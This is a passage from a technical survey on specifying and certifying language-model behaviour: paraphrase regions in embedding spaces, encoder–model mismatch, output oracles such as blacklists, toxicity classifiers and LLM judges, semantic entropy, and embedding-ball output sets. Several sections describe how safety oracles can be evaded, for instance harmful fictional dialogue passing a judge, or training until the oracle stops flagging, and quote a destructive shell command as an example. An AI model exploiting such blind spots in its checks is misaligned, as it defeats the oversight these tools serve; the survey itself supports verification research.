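Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set's quality. The set should contain a member close to any real altered picture, and real alterations should be likely when z is drawn at random. On small photographs with blur, weather and digital distortions, the closest member of the set had a mean error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random member. They then searched for the worst distortion within a radius that covered about three quarters of the encoded examples. Under this attack, a classifier with ordinary training was right on 10.1% of pictures, and one trained against the learned set was right on 55.6%.

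Both tests measure whether the set includes real alterations, but not whether everything in the set is a legitimate alteration. A decoder that could produce any picture would therefore pass the first test perfectly. Wong and Kolter rely on looking at examples to check that the alterations in the set are legitimate.

For text, this construction would remove the problem of padding, because the ball has the same number of coordinates however long the prompts are, and every point in it would decode to some string. However, a text decoder has to choose tokens, so its output jumps from one string to another as z varies, and the verifier would have to account for those jumps in the decoder before analyzing the language model. The first quality test also needs a distance between the decoded text and a real paraphrase. Wong and Kolter use the average squared difference between pixels for pictures,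 but a distance for text would have to measure meaning, which is what the construction was supposed to define.

### Describing a variation in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) defines a variation in images without collecting examples of it. The paper uses models that place pictures and text in the same embedding space. Such a model classifies a picture by finding the label whose vector is closest to the picture's, for example "A photo of a gyoza".

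To vary the shape of a dumpling, they write a second description, "A photo of triangular gyoza". The vectors of the two descriptions span a plane. They split the picture's vector into a part of length r in this plane and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it, and then rotate only the first part:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane. As the angle φ grows, the vector moves from the original description towards the triangular one, while everything unrelated to the two descriptions is meant to stay the same.

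Because the similarity to each label is a simple wave in φ, the researchers can calculate exactly where one label overtakes another. In their example, with the angles rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the prediction stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". If the second description is "A soft photo of gyoza", the prediction changes to "dumplings" at 0.63.

A developer might want to specify prompts this way, with descriptions such as "a polite request" and "a rude request", but the certificate would cover only a single curve through the embedding space, and most points on it would match no real input. Yang and colleagues retrieve the nearest real pictures to show roughly what a point represents. They also assume that cosine similarity measures how strongly a picture has a given quality. Their method works because their classifier takes the shared embedding directly as input, whereas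 a text generator does not take a sentence vector as input.

### When the encoder and the model disagree

Every region defined in a reference encoder's space has a further weakness because the encoder is not the model being verified. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the possible effects of this mismatch. In their setup, an attacker may use any paraphrase within a distance η of the original, as measured by the reference encoder, and wants to move the target model's internal vector as far as possible.

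Suppose that a prompt can vary in vocabulary and in formality. One unit of vocabulary change moves the prompt's vector by 1 in both the reference encoder and the target model. One unit of formality change moves it by 0.1 in the reference encoder but by 2 in the target. With η = 0.1, the attacker can make a tenth of a unit of vocabulary change, which moves the target's vector by 0.1, or a full unit of formality change, which moves it by 2. Both changes move the reference encoder's vector by the same distance, but the formality change has twenty times the effect on the target.

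Real prompts can vary in many directions at once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore approximate small changes by a vector u and define two matrices, A and B, such that uᵀAu is the squared movement in the target and uᵀBu the squared movement in the reference encoder. The worst ratio is

λ* = max over u ≠ 0 of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu),

which mathematicians call the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B. The attacker can move the target by up to η√λ*. In the example, λ* is (2 / 0.1)² = 400, which gives 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the encoder does not react at all to some change that affects the target, the ratio has no upper limit, and no radius η is small enough to be safe.

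A large movement does not necessarily change the label. Let γ be the distance from the target's vector to the decision boundary, and let Σ be the same kind of ratio as λ* but counting only movement at right angles to that boundary. In the approximate model, some paraphrase within the budget changes the label exactly when

η√Σ > γ.

Since Σ is never larger than λ*, the label cannot change if η√λ* ≤ γ. This test is cautious because the label may stay the same even when the condition fails. In the example, if the boundary is at a distance of 1 and formality moves the vector by 2 parallel to it, the condition fails but the label stays the same.

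They tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial news, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the reference encoder. For the 185 sentences they analysed with generated paraphrases, λ* was typically about 30 times as large as Σ, so most of the worst-case movement did not affect the label. The approximate model predicted that an attacker with a large enough budget could change the label of about 97% of the sentences. The actual paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, changed the label of about 39%. With only 4 paraphrases per sentence, this fell to 11%.

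The gap arises partly because the approximation overstates the danger for large changes, and partly because the number of paraphrases is small. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a successful attack proves a sentence is vulnerable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is safe. Their analysis also covers a single decision, whereas a text generator makes one at every token.

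Defining the region with the target model's own vectors would prevent disagreement between the two models, but it would exclude any paraphrase that moves the target's vector a long way. Those paraphrases are the most likely to change the model's behaviour, so the certificate would cover mainly wordings that the model already treats alike.

The choice of reference encoder also changes which prompts are in the set. Casadio and colleagues kept only rewordings whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.6. Of Vicuna's rewordings of the robot questions, 67% passed with the smallest of their three encoders and 82% with the largest. A specification therefore has to include the encoder as well as the radius.

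### How often do rewordings keep the meaning?

All the constructions that start from generated text assume that the rewordings are good. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to check this on 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences. The annotators rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and decided whether the original's label was still correct for the reworded sentence. The table gives the share of pairs for which each annotator judged the label still correct.

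| Rewordings | Pairs | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, changed by rules | 110 | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions, rewritten by Vicuna | 50 | 78% | 70% |
| Medical queries, changed by rules | 80 | 90% | 98% |
| Medical queries, rewritten by Vicuna | 50 | 88% | 74% |

The rules unsurprisingly do better, since they make small changes such as typing errors and repeated words. For Vicuna's robot questions, the annotators called the label wrong in 20% and 24% of cases and were unsure about the rest. For its medical queries, they could not decide in most of the doubtful cases.

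The annotators often disagreed about which pairs had kept their label. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always match, was only 0.29. Such measures tend to be low when most items get the same rating, so this doesn't mean that the annotators disagreed most of the time. Agreement on similarity of meaning was moderate, and even a high similarity rating did not guarantee that the label was kept. In one pair, the original question was whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the rewording was whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as very similar but said that the label had changed, since the second question is no longer about the chatbot.

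Each box encloses up to five of Vicuna's rewordings. If a fifth of the rewordings have the wrong label, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Before any filtering, most boxes for robot questions could therefore enclose at least one sentence that does not belong there.

Casadio and colleagues report a much smaller figure for embedding error, their term for the percentage of boxes that are verified but contain a sentence from the wrong class. It was zero for medical queries and at most 0.09% for robot questions, or 3 boxes out of 3,400. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?".

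This is only partly reassuring, because the 3,400 boxes include those that the verifier failed to prove. It proved only about 744 for this network, so the rate among proved boxes is about 0.4%. The measure also counts only rewordings of sentences that the dataset had placed in the other class. If Vicuna changed the meaning of a robot question, the result still counts as a robot question, so the measure misses the errors that the annotators found.

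If a prompt with a different meaning falls inside the box, the consequence depends on what the box is for. If the box contains questions that a filter must catch, the filter will also catch a harmless question that falls inside it. If the box contains prompts that someone has declared safe, a dangerous prompt may be certified as safe.

Because human checks are slow, Tran used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether 313 pairs produced by the catalogue's transformations had the same meaning. It judged that changes to formatting, padding and conventions such as quotation marks preserved the meaning in every case, while changes to words did so in 74% of cases. The average preservation rate was 67% for transformations that ought to preserve meaning and 15% for a control group that deliberately changed the content, so the model can evidently distinguish large differences from small ones.

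It is more doubtful whether the judge can decide individual cases. It gave low scores to changes in characters, such as look-alike letters, that a person could easily read. Tran describes these scores as low by design, but accepting that means trusting Tran's view of the meaning over the judge's scores. The judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", even though this changes the question. Tran also compared the judge's verdicts with the cosine similarity of the embeddings and found a rank correlation of 0.57, so the two automatic measures of meaning agreed only moderately. All 313 pairs come from six input texts, which are too few to establish how often any one transformation preserves meaning in general.

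## How can acceptable answers be defined when there is no fixed label?

For prose, the output set is whatever the oracle accepts. Let O(x, y) be 1 if the oracle accepts answer y to prompt x, and 0 if it does not. For each prompt, this splits all possible strings into two classes, and r(x) becomes

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) × O(x, y),

where the sum runs over every string y. The model and the oracle together form a classifier with two labels, except that the label can change from one sample to the next.

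Wadhwa and colleagues require an oracle to be deterministic and to return a verdict on any text in finite time. Within those limits, it can be anything from a word list to a large language model. More expressive oracles capture more of what people mean by "harmful" or "correct", but it is harder to tell which answers they accept.

### From banned words to language-model judges

The simplest oracle rejects any answer that contains a banned string. To measure whether models leak personal data, Wadhwa and colleagues search each answer for 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Anyone who reads the list can predict which answers the oracle will reject and which addresses it will miss, such as one that isn't on the list or one written as "jane dot doe at example dot com".

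Such rules also ignore context. One of the paper's examples defines a safe shell command as one that does not contain "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions), or the path of a password file. This rule rejects "echo rm", which only prints two letters, and accepts "find . -delete", which deletes everything in the current folder.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses blacklists of three terms to detect harmful answers to dangerous questions. Some answers it lists as harmful include a warning that the activity is illegal. People may disagree about whether the warning makes an answer less harmful, but a blacklist cannot take it into account. The paper also uses the same blacklist for a request with a stated lawful purpose and one with a stated violent purpose. An oracle that checks only the answer cannot tell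 these requests apart.

For program code, an oracle can use a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Wadhwa and colleagues use one that combines 26 text patterns with 38 queries about the structure of C and C++ code. It checks the model's completion together with the code before it, so the result depends on the prompt. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do something dangerous, so static analysers approximate, and code that passes may still be unsafe. In one experiment, reasoning models drafted code before giving their final answer. The analyser accepted 164 drafts by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, but after 80 of them the final answer was provably insecure more than 10% of the time. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line.

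Harmful prose has no fixed grammar that a query could match, so developers use trained classifiers. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues use Detoxify, a neural network that scores a text, and reject any answer with a score of at least 0.5. The oracle is deterministic because the same text always gets the same score. However, the output set then consists of every text the network scores below 0.5, including any it scores wrongly, and nobody can specify that set without referring to the network.

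A language-model judge can also apply written guidelines to a prompt and its answer. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies judges, such as Llama Guard, that label answers as safe or unsafe. It avoids random verdicts by using the judge's probabilities instead of sampling a word. If the judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.18, the score for "unsafe" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The specification must fix the judge's weights, threshold and instructions, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that rewording the instructions changes the verdicts.

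Nazeri and colleagues also allow a human moderator to act as the oracle. A person would understand more than any of these programs, but people disagree, and a verifier may need thousands of verdicts for a single prompt.

### Answers that entail each other

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group answers by meaning without deciding which are right. They treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" once and "It's Paris" another time. The method first attaches the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. A network trained to recognise whether one text follows from another then labels the pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The test is repeated with the two texts swapped, and the answers share a cluster only if both runs return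 "entailment".

The clusters are {Paris, It's Paris}, with a total probability of 0.9, and {London}, with 0.1. Semantic entropy measures how widely the model's answers spread over such clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) ln P(C | x).

Semantic entropy here is 0.33, compared with 0.94 if every string counts as its own cluster. It is 0 for a model whose answers always have the same meaning.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and used semantic entropy to find wrong answers that vary from sample to sample. On average across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a question the model got wrong had higher semantic entropy than one it got right about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings. They point out that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.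 If a model always gives Sydney as Australia's capital, the entropy is 0 even though the answer is false. Low semantic entropy therefore cannot define the set of correct answers.

A developer can turn the entailment test into an oracle by fixing a reference answer and accepting any answer equivalent to it. The result depends on how detailed the reference is. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The test put these in different clusters because the year does not entail the day. With "1998" as the reference, the oracle would reject the more precise answer. The developer could require entailment only from the answer to the reference, but the oracle would then also accept "5 March 1998", which entails the right year but gives the wrong day.

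The network that tests entailment also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several answer-clustering methods against a human rater's groupings. Two methods based on entailment and one based on embeddings agreed with the rater on roughly 79% to 89% of pairs, and none was best on every measure.

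Entailment networks are particularly unreliable when answers differ in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The networks gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, and gave 0.27 to pairs of a full sentence and a bare name. The pairs were chosen to expose this weakness, so the error rate on ordinary samples is presumably lower. Hoche and colleagues conclude that entailment is the wrong relation for this purpose, and that a test should check whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question.

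Errors can also make the clusters depend on the order of the answers. True mutual entailment is transitive, so Kuhn and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. Suppose the network judges a equivalent to b, and b equivalent to c, but wrongly judges a and c different. If a comes first, b joins it and c starts a new cluster, but if b comes first, all three end up together. Order no longer matters if each answer is compared with a fixed reference answer, although the network can still make errors.

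Long answers are harder to compare because two texts may agree on some claims and not on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy for each claim. An oracle that checks claims this way must give about seven correct verdicts per biography. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven are right only about 70% of the time.

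### When a partial answer settles the verdict

A set of acceptable texts is prefix-closed if every beginning of an acceptable text is also acceptable, so once a text becomes unacceptable, no continuation can make it acceptable again. Nazeri and colleagues assume this for harmful answers and compare them to a robot hitting an obstacle, since no later movement undoes the collision. Specialists in formal verification call such requirements safety properties.

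The assumption greatly reduces a verifier's work. If answers can have up to twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and one answer breaks the rule at its fifth token, a single verdict covers more than 10⁷⁰ possible continuations.

If a partial answer leaks data, every continuation of it does too, because an address that a user has read stays leaked. This isn't true of rules that require an answer to contain something. If a chatbot has to disclose that it is a machine, "Yes, I'm" fails but "Yes, I'm an AI" passes. Wadhwa and colleagues handle a similar case, a rule that answers must be dates such as 2024-10-15, by accepting any partial text that can still become a valid date. The same approach would do little for disclosure, because every unfinished answer can still be continued into one that discloses. A rule that bans a word can also reject a partial answer but accept its continuation.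 For example, a rule against the whole word "kill" rejects "They kill" but not "They killed time".

Retractions are harder to classify, such as the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Sorry, that's wrong, it's Canberra." If the property is that the model never states a falsehood, this answer fails despite the correction. If the property is instead that the user ends up with the right answer, the full text passes even though its first sentence alone fails, so the set of acceptable answers is not prefix-closed.

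A verifier that wrongly treats the model's first answer as final will prove a false bound. Suppose that a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and otherwise begins with "Sydney", but corrects itself in 40% of those cases. The user gets the right answer with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, but a verifier that stops at "Sydney" would report a probability of at most 0.7.

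BEAVER, the tool that Wadhwa and colleagues built to bound r(x) for one prompt, at first accepted only prefix-closed properties. A later version evaluates complete answers and checks partial ones only where a violation is certain to remain however the answer continues. For toxicity, they guarantee this by defining an answer as unacceptable if any beginning of it scores at least 0.5. This rule can reject harmless text. For example, it may reject the sentence "'Shut up, you idiot' is not something a teacher should say" because it begins with an insult. For insecure code, they assume that once partial code matches one of the analyser's rules, any continuation will match it too.

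### Writing the requirement in logic

Defining acceptable answers with a formula would avoid the need for classifiers and judges, and researchers have tried to produce such formulas automatically from requirements in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

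A wrong translation is easy to overlook because it is usually a valid formula. Take the requirement that an agent must log in before it reads any data. In temporal logic, which describes the order of events, a correct version is

¬read W login,

meaning that no reading happens until a login does. A careless translator might instead write a formula meaning that a login happens at some point. An agent that reads the data first and logs in afterwards satisfies this second formula, and a verifier would prove it without complaint. Dantas and colleagues describe the result as false assurance.

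Their evidence is thin. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, and each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Their search also ended in May 2026, so newer models may translate better. But even a perfect translator would solve only part of the problem for prose. A computer can record whether an agent has logged in, but judging whether "the answer gives medical advice" requires a separate oracle, because logic can only combine such verdicts.

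### How the oracle's errors affect the guarantee

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle. A proof shows how often the oracle would reject the model's answers, which can differ from how often the answers are harmful because the oracle can make mistakes.

Let v be the true share of answers that violate the property, and m the share of violations that the oracle misses. The oracle then rejects at least v(1 − m) of all answers. If a proof shows that it rejects at most u, it follows that

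v ≤ u / (1 − m).

Suppose the proof gives u = 1% and the oracle misses a fifth of the violations in every kind of answer. The true rate can then be modestly higher, up to 0.01 / 0.8 = 1.25%.

The correction fails if the misses are concentrated in one kind of answer. Suppose a test set contains violations in five equally common styles, and the oracle catches all of them except those written as fictional dialogue. It again misses a fifth of the violations. But if the model under verification always responds to a certain prompt with harmful fictional dialogue, the oracle rejects none of its answers, although all of them violate the property. The miss rate measured on the test set therefore can't be used to correct the result for this prompt.

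Training against the oracle can cause the same problem. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the oracle catches 80% of them. The developer trains the model until the oracle no longer rejects anything, which removes the harmful answers the oracle can detect but may leave the rest. If the rest remain, 2% of answers are still harmful, but the formula gives 0 / 0.8 = 0 because the oracle now misses all of them.

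False alarms matter when the aim is to prove that a model is unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues classify a prompt as risky if they can prove that more than 10% of the answers break the rule. If Detoxify wrongly rejected 11% of the answers to some prompt, that prompt could count as risky even if none of the answers were toxic. In response to concerns about unreliable oracles, Wadhwa and colleagues argue that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) use the same oracles, so they would be undermined too. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem for verification.

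### Guarantees for the judge itself

Lamb and colleagues try to bound the error of the judge. Write h(x, y) for its verdict on an answer and z(x, y) for the correct label. They bound

R = Pr[h(x, y) ≠ z(x, y)],

the probability of a wrong verdict when the prompts come from a fixed distribution and the answers from a fixed model. The bound holds with 95% confidence over the choice of labelled examples.

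Their method uses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives an upper limit on a model's error on new data, based on its error on the training data and a penalty for complexity. They adapt an existing judge to the labelled examples by training a small number of extra parameters, then compress these into as few bits as possible. An adaptation that fits into few bits can't memorise many labels, so good performance on the training data is likely to extend to new data. The penalty therefore depends on the number of bits per labelled example.

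LoRA, a common adaptation method, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on a dataset of about 300,000 examples, and the resulting bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The new method, LoRA-GT, can use a single number for each of the judge's 32 layers. At two bits per number, plus 16 bits for a shared scale, the adaptation takes 80 bits. The table gives results for the smallest Llama Guard model tested, adapted with LoRA-GT.

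| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error on test data | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

With enough data, the bounds are close to the measured error. The best bound on BeaverTails was 16.9%, for a judge with a test error of 16.2%. But a tight bound does not make the judge accurate, and this one still gets about one verdict in six wrong. Compression also increased the error, as the same judge adapted with ordinary LoRA had a test error of 14.1%.

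The bound counts misses and false alarms together, so it is a poor guide to the miss rate when violations are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe has an error of 1% but misses every violation. A developer can use the bound by adding it to the share of answers that the judge rejects. With at most 1% rejected and an error of at most 16.9%, no more than 17.9% of answers can be harmful. This limit holds even if the misses are concentrated, but it is far weaker than 1.25%.

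The bound also applies only on average over the distribution that the labelled examples came from. That distribution may include attacks, as Egida's does, but the developer needs a new bound after changing the model, its decoding settings, its system prompt or the mix of prompts. The judge can still be wrong every time on some rare prompts, so the bound cannot support a worst-case guarantee. It assumes that the labels are correct, which in practice means trusting whoever wrote them.

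A simpler approach is to test a finished judge on fresh labelled examples. With 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured error. Lamb and colleagues found that such bounds became tighter than theirs on the two smallest datasets once they set aside about 10% of the examples for testing. Their method is most useful when there are too few labels to set any aside.

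A developer can also use fresh examples to measure directly how often the judge misses harmful answers. Suppose people collect a random sample of 1,000 harmful answers from the model's output, and the judge misses 200 of them. The same inequality gives a miss rate of at most 23.9%, so if the judge rejects at most 1% of all answers, at most 0.01 / 0.761 = 1.31% are harmful. But if only about 1% of answers are harmful, people would have to read around 100,000 answers to find 1,000 harmful ones.

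## Can a region of an embedding space stand for a set of answers?

Classifiers and judges define an output set that nobody can describe without running them. Geometry offers something simpler. Take a question with a known answer, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and call this reference answer y\*. An encoder E turns it into a vector, and the output set consists of every answer whose vector lies within a distance r of that vector:

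Y = {y : ‖E(y) − E(y\*)‖ ≤ r}.

The embedding region is a ball. If the encoder gives every vector length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Limiting the distance from the ball's center to r is then the same as requiring a cosine similarity of at least τ = 1 − r²/2 with the center, so a radius of 0.316 corresponds to a threshold of 0.95.

Because the reference vector is fixed, the cosine is a weighted sum of the coordinates of E(y), so membership is a single linear inequality, the kind of condition verifiers handle best. The developer also doesn't need to list approved sentences or write careful instructions for a judge. Software already uses such sets. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists several examples, including an evaluator in LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models. By default, the evaluator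 counts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference is at least 0.8.

The cost is that the encoder joins the system to be verified. For a model f that returns one answer per prompt, the query becomes

∀x ∈ X: cos(E(f(x)), E(y\*)) ≥ τ.

A tool that generates answers one at a time can run the encoder on each answer. But a tool that propagates a region of prompts through the language model must also propagate it through the discrete token choices and then through the encoder, which is a second transformer. It usually can't stop early either, because a ball is not prefix-closed. An unfinished answer may lie outside the ball and its continuation inside, or the other way round.

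Whether the ball contains the right answers is a separate problem, and it is the output version of the embedding gap. If even one wrong answer lies closer to the reference than a correct one, no radius can include all the correct answers and exclude all the wrong ones.

### Certifying that outputs stay inside a ball

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) presents a method for proving a closely related statement, that if the input changes a little, the output stays within a certain distance of the original output. The method builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times, labels each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the share of each label by much.

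Voting needs outputs that coincide, which pictures, boxes and vectors rarely do. Kumar and Goldstein therefore take the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and return its centre, f̄(x). Now consider every input x′ within a distance ε of x. Suppose that, for each of them, a ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the outputs produced by noisy versions of x′. Then

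d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R,

where d is the distance between outputs. The proof is short. The ball around f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs for x′, and the smallest ball around f̄(x′) contains at least half of them, so the two balls share at least one point. That point is at most R from f̄(x). It is also at most R from f̄(x′), because the smallest ball for x′ cannot be larger than one that already contains half of its outputs. The triangle inequality does the rest.

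It is impossible to sample around every x′, so R must be computed from samples around x alone. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a ball contains a share p of the outputs around x, then it contains a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) of the outputs around x′, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = σ, the ball must contain about 87% of the outputs around x to guarantee 55% around x′. Kumar and Goldstein aim slightly above one half to allow for sampling error. Finding the smallest ball exactly is often too slow, so in practice the method returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. For a face detector, the typical certificate guaranteed that the box drawn around a face would keep at least 80% overlap under attack.

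For a text generator, the output would be the answer's vector, and the bound becomes rather loose. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which raises the bound from 3R to 10R. If enough of the sampled answers have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the central one, then R = 0.05, and the certificate permits a distance of 0.5, or a similarity as low as 0.5. Angles do obey the triangle inequality, but a similarity of 0.95 is an angle of 18.2 degrees, and three times that is 54.6 degrees, which is still a similarity of only 0.58. Hoche and colleagues found that a general-purpose encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact, so a ball this wide would easily include answers that get the key fact wrong.

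The certificate is also relational, because the ball is centred on the model's own typical answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia under any amount of noise gets a perfect certificate. To obtain an absolute property, the developer would have to measure the distance from the centre to a reference answer and add it to the bound.

On the input side, a developer could add Gaussian noise to the vectors of the prompt's tokens, but the guarantee would cover small changes to those vectors, not paraphrases. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths text classifiers by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. This is closer to what users do, but it still leaves out rewordings with a different structure. The number of samples is another obstacle. By default, Kumar and Goldstein use 10,000 samples to find the centre and a million to certify it. For a language model, each sample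 is a complete answer, and the certificate applies to a system that picks the most central of thousands of answers, which chatbots don't do in practice.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, keep the smoothing but replace the ball with an oracle. Their models read a picture and a text prompt. They add noise to the picture and let a language model sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, or into harmful and harmless ones, and then the largest group wins. If its probability is at least p, no change to the picture smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can displace it. They also correct for an oracle that errs at a rate e. If the oracle assigns a share q of the answers to the winning group, the true share is

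p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe lower bound for p whenever q exceeds one half. This holds only if both kinds of error are equally likely. Suppose the oracle passes a fifth of harmful answers as harmless and never errs in the other direction. If it labels 60% of the answers harmless, only 50% actually are. Seferis and colleagues keep the text prompt fixed throughout and leave word-level or character-level noise to future work.

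### A false copy can be closer than a true rewrite

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tests whether distance in an embedding space separates factually correct text from incorrect text. A language model wrote two versions of passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and reading exercises. One was a rewrite that was supposed to change the style but keep every fact, and the other was a near-copy with one fact altered. For a passage about charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface, the near-copy only replaces magnesium with beryllium, while the rewrite keeps the magnesium but pads the sentence with phrases such as "in this highly detailed scientific work".

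Adeola used F2LLM-v2-80M, an encoder with 80 million parameters, to measure how similar each version was to the original passage, and then retrained the encoder to do better. The table gives the results for 8,327 test passages.

| | Original encoder | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of the true rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| Mean similarity of the altered copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
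| Cases where the rewrite is closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

With the original encoder, the altered copy was closer to the original passage than the rewrite was in 99.58% of cases. In those cases, any threshold τ low enough to admit the rewrite also admits the copy, so no ball centred on the original passage can include the rewrite and exclude the copy. A suitable radius exists for only about 35 of the 8,327 passages, and each of those may need a different one.

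Putting a small ball around each of several reference answers would not help much, because each reference has its own false copies. A similarity of 0.9919 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, and one of 0.8269 to about 34. Balls small enough to exclude the copies would contain little except sentences that repeat a reference nearly word for word, so the developer would again have a list of approved sentences.

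The test is harsher than most real answers would be, because the rewrites average 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals and the copies, and longer rewrites tended to be further from the original. In the quarter of cases with the least padding, the copy was still closer to the original by 0.119 on average, but even those rewrites were up to three and a half times as long as the original, so the test cannot show what happens when the lengths match. It also covers only one small encoder, and nobody checked by hand that the rewrites kept the facts.

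To retrain the encoder, Adeola used 66,610 further triples of original A, rewrite P and altered copy. The loss for each is

−log [exp(s(A, P)/0.05) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/0.05)],

where s is the cosine similarity and D runs over all the rewrites and altered copies in the same training batch. The loss shrinks as the correct rewrite becomes more similar to the original than everything else in the batch. After training, the rewrite was closer on average, but the copy still won in about 71% of individual cases. The two results are compatible because the successes have large margins. For the average difference to be +0.033 when only 29% of cases come out right, the margin in those cases must average at least 0.11.

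Retraining also made some similarity scores worse. The score for one summary of a football article fell from 0.910 to 0.449, apparently because the summary left out details, although experts had rated it fully consistent with the article. Another summary combined names from its article with false claims about a player, and its score rose from 0.410 to 0.895. With the original encoder, a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted the first summary and rejected the second. After retraining, any threshold low enough to accept the first also accepts the second.

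Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, offer an explanation for such trade-offs. Developers usually train encoders for search, where texts about the same things should end up close together. This pushes a sentence's vector towards the sum of its parts' vectors, and a sum does not depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" lands close to "the man bit the dog". They argue that for any fixed threshold there are slightly edited sentences for which the test will either accept a change of meaning or reject a paraphrase. They adapt proofs about models that match pictures with captions, and their argument relies on the assumption about sums, so it supports a strong tendency better than a strict impossibility.

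Their experiments are consistent with this tendency. They trained four encoders to push apart sentences that differ in a negation, a spatial relation or who did what to whom. The training helped with negations and spatial relations, and less clearly with swapped roles, but search quality fell by 8% to 9% for three of the encoders and by 40% for the fourth. A small transformer that received the similarity of every token in one text to every token in the other was much better at rejecting the edited sentences. But this network is a learned judge that needs both texts at once and uses the whole table of similarities, so the answers it accepts no longer form a ball around one vector.

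### What changes when the word overlap is the same

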